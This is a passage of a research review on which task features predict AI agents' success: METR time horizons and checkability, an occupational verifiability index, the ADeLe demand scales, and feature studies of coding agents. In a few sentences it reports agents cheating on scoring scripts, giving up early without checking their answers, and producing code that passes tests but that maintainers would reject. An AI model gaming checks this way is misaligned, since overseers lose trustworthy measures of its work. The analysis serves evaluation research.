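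Suppose Greenblatt's factor of 20 also applies within METR's suite, between tasks with a certain kind of check and tasks without it. Suppose too that an agent has a 12-hour horizon on the tasks without the check, and that task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours. The check would then raise the average success rate by only about 16 percentage points, because the agent already solves most of the shorter tasks. The next table shows how often a study of 150 tasks would detect a difference of this size if residuals typically vary by 30 points for other reasons.

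| Tasks with the check | Tasks without it | Standard error | Chance of detection if it is the only factor | Chance after correcting for 25 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 4.9 points | 95% | 65% |
| 135 | 15 | 8.2 points | 62% | 18% |
| 145 | 5 | 13.6 points | 32% | 4% |

The effect is the same size in every row, but it is harder to detect when few tasks lack the check, because those few give a poor estimate of how agents do on such tasks. So the null result is some evidence against a 16-point effect for a factor that half the tasks have, but almost none for a factor that nearly every task has.

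However, range restriction doesn't completely explain away the evidence against the hypothesis. Agents can't always check a task that METR can score automatically, so METR's suite can include both tasks that agents can check and tasks that only METR can check. Greenblatt expects the larger gap to be between these two kinds. The suite lacks a third kind of task, which is hard for anyone to check. If the first two kinds are both common in the suite, the analysis should have had a reasonable chance of finding the gap between them.

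The effect might also be concentrated in longer tasks. Repeated testing helps most when an agent would otherwise accumulate mistakes over days of work, and few of METR's tasks are that long. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so better checks could raise its success rate on these tasks by at most 6 percentage points.

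Controlling for human completion time may also hide part of the effect. Suppose a task takes a person two hours without tests and one hour with them, and an agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds 35% of the time without the tests and 50% with them. The tests help the agent considerably, but the time-horizon curve predicts exactly these rates for two-hour and one-hour tasks, so the residual is zero in both cases. The analysis can only detect a benefit to the agent beyond what the reduction in human completion time predicts.

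The yes-or-no ratings also discard information. If checkability follows a bell curve and a rater splits the tasks at the midpoint, the correlation with success shrinks by about a fifth, so 150 tasks are about as informative as 96 with exact ratings. The author spot-checked some of GPT-5.4's ratings and found them reasonable, but thought some of the definitions were vague.

Cheating could also bias the results against the hypothesis. METR scores an attempt as zero if the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. An agent with access to a scoring script has more opportunity to game it, so some of the tasks that are easiest to check may look harder than they are.

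The analysis also considered the factors one at a time. If checkable tasks in the suite require more new ideas than the others, the added difficulty could cancel out the benefit of checking. Combining the factors doesn't solve this problem, because a task fails the test for "usable proxy and no novel ideas" if it lacks a proxy, needs new ideas, or both. A difference between tasks that pass and tasks that fail could therefore come entirely from novelty. Separating the two effects would require success rates for all four combinations of checkable or not and novel or not.

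### Agents without feedback

The null result seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' 2025 observation that agents struggled without clear feedback. Without an easy check, such as a set of tests, the models often had difficulty telling whether their answers were correct. The examples were two tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", in which the models had to guess a hidden function and each attempt to get information about it used substantial resources.

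Suppose the hidden function turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. It might double its input or raise 2 to the power of the input. Testing 3 would show which, since doubling gives 6 and the power gives 8. An agent with unlimited tests will soon notice a wrong guess, but one with only a few left has to choose them well and may have to submit an answer it can't confirm.

These two tasks show how a lack of checks can hurt performance, but not how much it usually does. Kwa and colleagues chose these examples after seeing models do badly on them, and both failures could occur even if the average effect across the suite were small. Limited testing also makes the tasks hard in other ways, because the agent must plan its experiments and can't take back a wasted one. A missing check is only one of the 16 factors in METR's messiness score.

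Agents also don't always use the checks they have. A rating of what an agent could check will predict success poorly if the agent often doesn't check. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed attempts by two models and found that o1, a model from 2024, gave up too early in 16 of 32, and GPT-4 did so in 8 of 31. This category includes submitting an answer without checking it. Newer models may be more careful, but in 2026 Greenblatt still had to remind his agents to keep going when they considered themselves finished.

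When agents do use a check, it can raise their scores more than it improves their work. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass will score well if the grader uses similar tests, even if the code is hard to maintain. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites a METR finding that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Greenblatt also found that the code quality was low in his two large projects. So even a clear link between checkability and success rates might partly reflect how graders define success.

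### Rating whole occupations for verifiability

Range restriction would be less of a problem in a study that covered many kinds of work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated 17,951 tasks from the O\*NET catalogue for how feasible it would be to train an AI to do them by trial and error. Language models first ruled out tasks that need a physical body, which were 43.9% of those scored, then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

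One dimension is how objectively someone can verify the result, which ranges from code that either runs or doesn't to psychotherapy, where professionals may disagree about whether treatment worked. Other dimensions include how easily software can simulate the task's setting, how quickly and precisely feedback arrives, and whether the work leaves something concrete to inspect. The index averages the eight scores and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 5.5 becomes 50.

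Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average score, at 56.1, and construction the lowest, at 7.6. Scores from three language models largely agreed, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 for individual tasks. But this agreement shows only that the models apply the instructions similarly. The scores could all be wrong about which tasks are easy to train on, and even if they are right, training may have little effect on success.

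The index can't show how much verifiability matters, because it includes no results from AI systems attempting the tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink chose to weight all eight dimensions equally, and they leave a comparison with actual automation to future work. The index also averages verifiability with seven other properties, so even if it predicted success perfectly, it wouldn't show which of the eight was responsible.

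The separate verification scores could be more useful. For a study of office work, Mertens and colleagues collected workers' ratings of AI answers for thousands of O\*NET tasks. Regressing those ratings on the verification scores, duration and the other seven dimensions would show whether AI does better on verifiable work across much of the economy. Overlap between the dimensions would make the estimate less precise. A single underlying pattern accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores, though tool accessibility (whether software can do the task through programmatic interfaces) is largely separate from it. If the seven dimensions besides tool accessibility are all equally correlated with one another, the standard error for verifiability would be about 1.9 times as large as it would be without overlap. Thousands of tasks could make up for that, but short written answers would reveal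 little about the long projects on which an agent has time to test and correct its work.

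## Which knowledge and cognitive demands predict success?

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates what a question requires of whoever answers it, such as knowledge of chemistry or logical reasoning, whereas length, messiness and checkability mostly describe the work and its setting. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions on 18 such scales. The ratings predicted quite well which questions a model would answer correctly. The strongest predictors included how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer, how hard the answer is to guess, and how much abstraction, logical reasoning and formal knowledge the question requires.

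The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which were presented at AI conferences in 2024. They include medical calculations, law-school admission questions and olympiad mathematics. All are text questions with an objectively right answer. Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of an earlier set because two AI graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The remaining questions differ little in how easily a grader can check them, so ADeLe can't show how much ease of checking matters.

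Fifteen models answered the questions. Six are OpenAI models, from the old Babbage-002 to o1, and five are versions of Meta's Llama 3. The other four are small models distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. Accuracy across the 15 models ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. All were available by early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

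### The 18 scales

Eleven scales describe cognitive abilities and five describe knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. The table shows how GPT-4o rated two of the questions. One is about a population, and the other requires medical knowledge and is about a 58-year-old man.

| Family | Scale | What it measures | Population question | Medical question |
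|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | finding specific elements in the material | 0 | 2 |
| | Verbal comprehension | understanding text | 1 | 3 |
| | Verbal expression | putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
| | Abstraction | forming new concepts and generalising from examples | 0 | 0 |
| | Identifying relevant information | recognising what helps to solve the problem | 2 | 2 |
| | Critical thinking | monitoring and steering one's own thinking | 1 | 2 |
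| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | recognising what one does and doesn't know | 1 | 1 |
| | Mind modelling | working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 |
| | Logical reasoning | applying rules to premises | 1 | 3 |
| | Quantitative reasoning | working with numbers and quantities | 1 | 2 |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | predicting how objects relate and interact in space | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | medicine, law, engineering and similar fields | 0 | 5 |
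| | Everyday knowledge | what most people pick up in daily life | 1 | 0 |
| | Formal sciences | mathematics, logic, computer science | 1 | 2 |
| | Natural sciences | physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields | 0 | 4 |
| | Social sciences | history, psychology, literature and similar fields | 0 | 0 |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere | 0 | 3 |
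| | Volume | how long a competent person needs, on a log scale | 1 | 2 |

A question's levels on all the scales make up its demand profile. Each question also has a 19th rating, unguessability, which is the percentage chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing. A multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options scores 75, and a good open-ended question scores close to 100.

A task can rate high on one scale and low on another. In the Sally–Anne test from psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

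### What a level means

The levels run from 0 to 5+, with 5+ covering everything from level 5 upwards. Zhou and colleagues based them on how large a random group of people has to be before it almost certainly includes someone who can answer. A question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 has at least a 95% chance of including such a person but a group of 100 does not. (They write that the level is the "highest" for which this holds, but the definition only works with the lowest, because a larger group is always more likely to include someone who succeeds.)

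This definition implies a range for the share of people who can answer. If 3% can, the chance that nobody in a group of 100 can is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so 3% is roughly the border between levels 2 and 3. On the knowledge scales, the levels also correspond loosely to stages of education:

| Level | Education, on the knowledge scales | Implied share of people who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 95% or more |
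| 1 | Elementary school | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Middle school | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | High school | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Graduate | less than 0.03% |

These shares are a rule of thumb. GPT-4o assigned the levels from written descriptions and examples, and Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate the scales against the proportions of people who succeed, which they left to later work.

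They also intend level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, meaning that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success, but the curves they fit don't behave this way. If a curve has a slope of 1 and reaches 50% success at level 4, the log-odds are 3 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, a drop of a third rather than half. This weakens any claim that one ability is twice another, but it doesn't affect their main predictor, because decision trees use only the order of the levels.

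### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each of 18 demand scales by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and fitting a falling S-shaped curve. The model's score on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 scores make up its ability profile. The method resembles METR's time horizon, but uses the level of demand instead of human completion time.

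Zhou and colleagues count a question at a given level of a scale only if none of its other 17 demands is rated higher. Using every question for every curve would be misleading. For example, the medical question is only at level 2 for identifying relevant information, but a model might fail it because it lacks the medical knowledge. That question therefore counts only at level 5 for applied sciences. The population question has no rating above 2, so it counts at level 2 for identifying relevant information.

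For example, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions count towards the natural-science curve of Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama model tested. The model answered 62% of these correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its natural-science ability is 4.3. It may still miss some questions below that level.

A model's measured ability depends less on which questions are in the test than its average score does. If someone added 500 copies of each level-5 question, Llama's average on these questions would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the curve, because the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions.

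Ability scores are harder to interpret for very weak and very strong models. Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which matches the level where the model succeeds half the time only if the curve starts near 100%. A weak model whose curve starts at 20% never reaches 50%, but it still gets an ability above zero. For strong models, the curve may cross 50% beyond level 5, where there are no separately rated questions. The fit also includes an artificial point that assumes 0% success at level 20 and has as much weight as all the real data together. For example, a model that succeeds on 90% of level-1 questions and loses 5 percentage points per level would still succeed on 70% at level 5. Its ability would be about 7, but that number depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on the artificial point.

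### Does the method isolate one demand?

The method caps every other demand at the level of the demand on the horizontal axis, so the other demands can rise along with it. For example, they can be no higher than 2 at level 2, but as high as 5 at level 5.

This can create a falling curve for a demand that has no effect at all. Suppose that success depends only on reasoning, at 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for reasoning levels 0 to 5. Suppose also that knowledge has no effect and is unrelated to reasoning, with equally many questions at every combination of levels. With all questions included, the success rate is 64% at every level of knowledge, which correctly shows no effect. With the cap, it falls steadily:

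| Knowledge level | Reasoning levels included | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 93% |
| 2 | 0–2 | 88% |
| 3 | 0–3 | 81% |
| 4 | 0–4 | 73% |
| 5 | 0–5 | 64% |

The cap keeps questions that are hard for other reasons from lowering the easy end of the curve. But the slope does not show how success changes when one demand rises and the others stay the same. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in their question set, and that the curves may be poorly calibrated for questions that combine several demands.

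Stricter methods need a larger number of suitable questions. Six levels on 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations, and few questions make only one kind of demand. Capping the other demands at level 2 throughout would discard most of the hard questions, whereas a joint model can use all of them.

The curves can also overestimate success on questions that combine several high demands. A 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems, mostly has demands of around 4 on these scales. Each curve predicts a success rate above 50% at level 4, but the model solved only 13.3% of the problems. The curves average over many questions with a single demand at level 4, whereas these problems have several.

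### What the ability profiles show

Despite these limits, the profiles show that size and training are linked to different abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models had higher knowledge abilities than small and distilled models. Models trained to reason step by step, including o1 and the distilled DeepSeek models, were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and mind modelling. This was true even of the distilled model with 7 billion parameters.

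The result for mind modelling is less certain than the others. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues warn that it is based on only around 300 questions. They were surprised that training for reasoning helped with social questions, and suggest that such questions often require separating what is true from what each person believes.

Increasing model size seemed to bring diminishing returns. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model had only slightly higher abilities than the second largest on nearly every scale. However, this is only one comparison per family, and the ability estimates for the strongest models are partly extrapolated.

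### Tests that measure something else

Demand profiles can also explain why a model does well on one "reasoning" test and badly on another. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question has demand levels of only 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for abstraction.

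The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier half of OlymMATH, but it also requires a lot of knowledge of natural and applied sciences, so the score is lower than the reasoning demands alone might suggest. Someone who treated both scores as measures of reasoning would mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of reasoning.

To check all 20 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark is sensitive to a demand if its questions average at least level 2 on that scale with a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the average is below 2 on every scale that it doesn't claim to measure. No benchmark did well on both, and several were sensitive only to demands that their designers had not intended to measure:

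| Benchmark | What its designers say it measures | Demands it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Spatial and logical reasoning | Abstraction, identifying relevant information |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, finding patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scan |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
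| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention and scan, identifying relevant information |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the specificity condition is very strict because a hard mathematics problem almost inevitably requires some attention and some judgement about what is relevant. The sensitivity results are more useful for studying which features matter because they reveal range restriction, a problem METR's tasks may have with checkability.

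Changing a test's format can also add demands. RIMO, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad problems, has one version with numerical answers and another that requires a series of correct proof steps. Its designers took the lower scores on the proof version as evidence of weak mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found only slightly higher reasoning demands in the proof version, but clearly higher demands for verbal expression and for monitoring one's own thinking. The grading method also differed, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

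### How well do the ratings predict success?

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success from the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that uses the average of the question's word embeddings. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

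Each predictor was tested on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training data. The table averages the results over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate models. Each model has its own predictor, so differences in strength between models can't inflate the AUC.

| Predictor | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
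|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities of success are from actual success rates. The researchers sort the predictions into ten groups, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If a group's average prediction is 75% and the model solves 71% of its questions, the gap is 0.04. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Predictions based on the demand ratings had a calibration error of only 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.02 on new ones.

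On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions, but they gave more accurate probabilities. Their main advantage was on unfamiliar tasks. The embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because words that appeared in easy questions in the training data appeared in hard ones elsewhere. The meaning of a rating such as "level 4 for logical reasoning" changes less from one benchmark to another.

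Success on new benchmarks is harder to predict for the strongest models than the averages suggest. According to the 2025 preprint, AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but AUC for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AUC is lower on new benchmarks because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few questions that are very hard for the best models. The shortage of hard questions is probably worse now, since today's models are much stronger than o1.

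An ability profile can also produce predictions without a trained predictor. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the question's demand from the model's ability and converted the difference to a probability with the logistic curve. They then combined these probabilities in an average that gives extra weight to low values. This formula reached an AUC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. It ranks questions by difficulty reasonably well, but its probabilities are much less accurate than the random forest's.

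### How many of the scales are needed?

A much simpler rating does surprisingly well. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. They also ran several ablations of the random forest:

| Ratings used | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most important of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
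| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings raises AUC by about 0.11 over the single difficulty rating on familiar and new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. For the two largest distilled DeepSeek models, the single rating does slightly better on new benchmarks (0.70 against 0.69, and 0.71 against 0.70). Much of the ability to predict success on new benchmarks may therefore come from measuring a question's overall difficulty.

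The single rating also had a smaller calibration error (0.001) on familiar tasks. But calibration is not enough on its own, because a predictor that always gives the model's average success rate is perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks and still can't distinguish an easy question from a hard one.

Six ratings instead of 19 are probably enough for someone who only needs a forecast, since using six lowers AUC by just 0.01 on new benchmarks. The true loss may be slightly larger, because Zhou and colleagues chose the six using results from the same questions. A single difficulty rating requires even less annotation, but it doesn't explain why a model is likely to fail or what kind of question would suit it better.

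Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success fairly well on their own, but removing them lowers AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so as a group they add little to the other features.

Volume is GPT-4o's estimate of human completion time, so this predictor is one of the few that combine time with many other features. Volume ranked eighth in importance among the 19 ratings. That is much weaker than the results for time on METR's tasks, but these questions cover a far narrower range of completion times.

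### Which scales matter most?

Zhou and colleagues measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the questions and recording how much worse the predictor became. The table gives the five most important features for each family of models. Higher numbers mean a larger drop in the predictor's performance.

| Rank | OpenAI models | Llama models | Distilled DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|
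| 1 | Calibrating knowns and unknowns (0.107) | Unguessability (0.128) | Calibrating knowns and unknowns (0.143) |
| 2 | Unguessability (0.100) | Logical reasoning (0.111) | Unguessability (0.082) |
| 3 | Abstraction (0.083) | Calibrating knowns and unknowns (0.085) | Abstraction (0.073) |
| 4 | Formal sciences (0.077) | Abstraction (0.084) | Natural sciences (0.065) |
| 5 | Logical reasoning (0.067) | Formal sciences (0.080) | Spatio-physical reasoning (0.061) |

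Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but isn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason step by step. This fits their ability profiles. If a model can handle the reasoning in most of the questions, the amount of reasoning a question requires no longer helps predict whether the model will succeed. The DeepSeek models are also small and have less knowledge, which may be why natural-science knowledge ranks higher for them. How much a demand matters therefore depends on the model as well as the questions, so a ranking from 2024 may not apply to a model from 2026.

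The high rank of calibrating knowns and unknowns is harder to interpret. This scale is the closest one in ADeLe to checkability, since someone who can tell what they know has some idea whether their answer is right. But it rates how much self-knowledge a question requires, not whether the answerer can run a test. The rating may also partly reflect general difficulty, because people and models are often less sure on harder questions.

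Because some of the scales overlap, the ranking, like ablation, tends to understate abstraction compared with unguessability. Zhou and colleagues found that most correlations between scales were low or moderate. Two exceeded 0.8, both involving abstraction, which correlated strongly with logical reasoning and with metacognition (the group of scales about monitoring one's own thinking and knowledge). Atypicality and volume also correlated strongly with other demands, but unguessability didn't.

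A correlation of 0.8 between two predictors would make the standard error of each one's regression coefficient at least 1.7 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. With 16,108 unrelated questions, the estimates would still be precise enough, but questions within a benchmark tend to have similar profiles, as do tasks within METR's families.

### Importance and slope are different things

A feature can be important in the joint predictor even if its own success curve is nearly flat. Spatio-physical reasoning is the clearest example. Zhou and colleagues correlated each scale with success, using only the questions where that scale's demand was the highest or tied for highest. Higher demand went with lower success on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning, which still ranked seventh in importance, ahead of volume and quantitative reasoning.

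One possible explanation is that the forest uses the rating to identify a type of question. Most of the questions have no spatial demand, so a non-zero rating might indicate a geometry problem, which could be harder for reasons that the other scales don't measure. This would improve predictions even if extra spatial difficulty had no effect on success. The rating would also help more on familiar benchmarks than on new ones, where it might indicate a different type of question.

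The curves for attention and scan are steep for all the models, with high success at levels 1 and 2 and failure at level 5, but attention ranked ninth in the joint predictor. Questions that require very careful attention tend to be demanding in other ways too, so the steep curves partly reflect those other demands and can overstate how much attention itself limits AI.

The two measures agree to some extent. Ranking features by importance gives a similar order to ranking them by their simple correlation with success across all questions (the two rankings correlate at 0.72). Neither measure shows how success changes when one demand rises and the others stay the same. Other demands can also rise along the curve, and the importance score shows how much the predictor relies on a feature but not whether higher levels make success less likely.

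### Harder questions, agents and propensities

The scales are open-ended in principle, but Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions above level 5, and the best models still succeeded on a substantial share of those at level 5. Since o1 already answered 84% of all the questions correctly, these questions leave little room to distinguish among much stronger models. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of instructions that would divide only the questions rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same, so researchers could still compare new models with old ones.

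The gap is larger for agents, because none of the questions requires a model to use tools, explore a changing environment or work for hours towards a goal, and few involve much spatial reasoning or social understanding. The 18 scales also omit several features that seem to matter for agents, such as whether a mistake is reversible or whether the agent can test its work. The results therefore can't show whether logical reasoning or specialist knowledge would still predict success on METR's longer tasks once the formula includes those features.

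Zhou and colleagues also want to extend the method to propensities, which are behavioral tendencies, such as risk-taking, rather than limits on what a system can do. This would require a different kind of curve. More logical ability should never make a question harder, but a system can fail by being either too cautious or too reckless. Success might therefore peak at a middle level of caution, and the best level could differ from task to task.

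## Which features matter in software tasks when all are entered together?

When Al-Haque and Johnson entered 54 features of coding tasks into one model, the best predictors of success were how large and scattered the correct fix is and how large the project is. Ge and colleagues used ratings of 15 broader properties, including how hard a fix is to verify. These ratings predict success well as a group, but Ge and colleagues don't report how much each one contributes. Neither study includes human completion time, so neither can show how much the other features add to predictions based on it.

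### Fifty-four features and one agent

Al-Haque and Johnson took their tasks from CoderForge-Preview, a public dataset of one AI agent's attempts to fix software issues. The agent was the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B in a scaffold called OpenHands. It averaged 4.8 attempts per task. An attempt counted as a success if the final code passed all the project's tests. The agent succeeded every time on 49.8% of the tasks, failed every time on 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%.

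Each task comes with a correct patch, the code changes that fix the issue. Programs computed all the features from this patch, the repository and the prompt, without human ratings.

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 13 | lines added, lines deleted, separate blocks of changed lines, distance between blocks, folders touched |
| Repository | 14 | number of files, size in bytes, top-level folders, files that share a name, test files |
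| Prompt | 27 | length, pronouns per sentence, prepositional phrases per clause, length of chains joined by "and" or "or" |

The tree ensembles reached an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.750 for logistic regression. The ensembles' result is more impressive than it would be in a study of many agents, because with only one agent a predictor can't score well just by separating strong agents from weak ones. Al-Haque and Johnson also predicted each task's success rate, where the ensembles reached an R² of about 0.41, compared with 0.17 for ridge regression.

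*Predicting AI Task Success from Annotated Task Features* attributes part of the remaining 59% of the variance to chance, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but that part must be small. The success rates have a standard deviation of 0.455, so their variance is 0.207. Only the tasks with mixed results show any randomness between attempts. Even if the agent succeeded exactly half the time on all of these, averaging over 4.8 attempts would leave a sampling variance of about 0.012, or 6% of the total variance.

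Another dataset gives nearly the same result. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,074 attempts by the same model and scaffold at 6,306 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for about 80% of the variation in the outcomes of single attempts. At that rate, chance would account for only about 5% of the variation in success rates averaged over 4.8 attempts. So most of the variation that the 54 features don't explain comes from stable properties of the tasks that nobody measured.

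Three patch features have the highest SHAP values: the number of lines deleted, the number of separate blocks of changed lines, and the average distance between those blocks. Higher values of all three are associated with failure. Together they make up 29% of the total SHAP value across 54 features. The number of lines deleted typically shifts the prediction by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to move an average task's predicted chance of success from 67% to either 58% or 76%. The next feature, the number of top-level folders in the repository, contributes less than half as much.

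### How much do the patch and the repository share?

Al-Haque and Johnson refitted the boosted trees with every combination of the three groups. AUC measures how well the trees predict whether the agent solves a task at least once, and R² measures how well they predict the agent's success rate.

| Features used | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.846 | 0.375 |
| Repository | 0.839 | 0.350 |
| Prompt | 0.599 | 0.025 |
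| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 0.401 |
| Patch and prompt | 0.850 | 0.380 |
| Repository and prompt | 0.839 | 0.361 |
| All | 0.863 | 0.406 |

Together, the patch and the repository reach an R² of only 0.401. If they carried separate information and their effects added up, the combined R² would be 0.725, the sum of their individual values.

Subtraction gives a rough division of that 0.401:

- The patch adds 0.051 to what the repository already explains (0.401 − 0.350).
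- The repository adds 0.026 to what the patch already explains (0.401 − 0.375).
- The other 0.324 is available from either group.

About 81% of the explained variation is therefore shared among the feature groups, so removing one group at a time doesn't measure it. The data can't show which group is responsible for it.

One possible explanation is that larger projects need more scattered fixes. Project size could then make tasks hard partly by making the fixes more complicated, and the two groups of features would describe different stages of the same difficulty.

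### Is the model recognising projects?

The high scores may partly come from recognising individual projects. Al-Haque and Johnson randomly assigned 80% of their 45,769 tasks to the training set and the rest to the test set. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, an average of 29 each, so a typical test task has more than 20 tasks from the same project in the training set.

Suppose a project has 1,847 files and 23 top-level folders, and the agent failed nearly all of the project's training tasks. A tree can learn to predict failure for projects with almost exactly those numbers. It would then predict outcomes well on the project's test tasks without having learned anything general about size. Patch features could help in a similar way if each project's fixes have a characteristic form.

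This would also help explain why tree ensembles beat logistic regression so clearly. Hundreds of trees can pick out one project by its file count, which logistic regression can't do with a weighted sum. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that the relationship between features and success is non-linear, which may also be right.

The task collections could have the same effect as projects. About four-fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith and the rest from SWE-rebench. If one collection is easier and its patches and repositories differ from the other's, patch and repository features could both predict success by indicating which collection a task came from.

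A stricter test would keep all of a project's tasks together in either the training set or the test set, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. Until someone runs that test on these 54 features, the AUC of 0.863 shows only how well they predict success on new tasks from projects already in the training data.

One result suggests that the project a task comes from doesn't always matter so much. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) fits a regression to agents' results on 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Its controls include the length of the report, the size of the correct patch, a human estimate of how long the fix takes, and the language model used. When the regression also gave each repository its own baseline, the estimated variation between repositories was zero. But SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 repositories, far too few to represent the 1,553 in the larger study.

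### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Adding all 27 prompt features to the patch and repository features raises overall AUC by only 0.002. However, Al-Haque and Johnson found that prompt features were more prominent in predictions for tasks of middling difficulty. Of the 575 test tasks whose predicted chance of success was within five percentage points of the average, 70.3% had at least one prompt feature among the five that contributed most to the prediction. The figure was 26.8% for the easiest tenth of tasks and 6.8% for the hardest tenth.

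Part of this pattern follows from the choice of tasks. A task is near the average when its patch and repository features contribute little or cancel each other out. When the large contributions are missing, small ones rank higher even if they are no bigger than usual. The 70.3% is also less striking because half of the 54 features describe the prompt, and a random ranking would put at least one of them in the top five 97% of the time.

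A better test would check whether removing the prompt features makes predictions worse for these 575 tasks, but Al-Haque and Johnson don't report one. Their result makes it plausible that wording sometimes makes the difference between success and failure, but it doesn't show that rewriting a prompt would help.

The prompt features also mostly measure grammar. A sentence with several pronouns may be clear to someone who knows the project, and a short, simple sentence may leave out a fact the agent needs. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that their features capture only the conditions for ambiguity. The weak results are therefore little evidence about whether a good description helps. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* addresses that question more directly by recording which types of information each report contains.

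### Fifteen ratings and many agents

Ge and colleagues tried to capture more of a task's meaning. They had language models rate 28 properties and chose by hand 15 that seemed useful on all four of their benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the first 12 in the table, and GPT-5.4 rated the last three after exploring each task's files.

| Describes | Feature | A high rating means that... |
|---|---|---|
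| Problem | Solution hint | the description gives away the solution |
| | Domain knowledge | the task needs highly specialised knowledge |
| | Logical reasoning | the task needs deep reasoning about edge cases or system behaviour |
| | Atypicality | the task is of a rare or new kind |
| | Verification difficulty | it is hard to tell whether a solution is correct |
| | Error specificity | the description includes the exact error or failure |
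| | Debugging complexity | finding the cause takes deep investigation |
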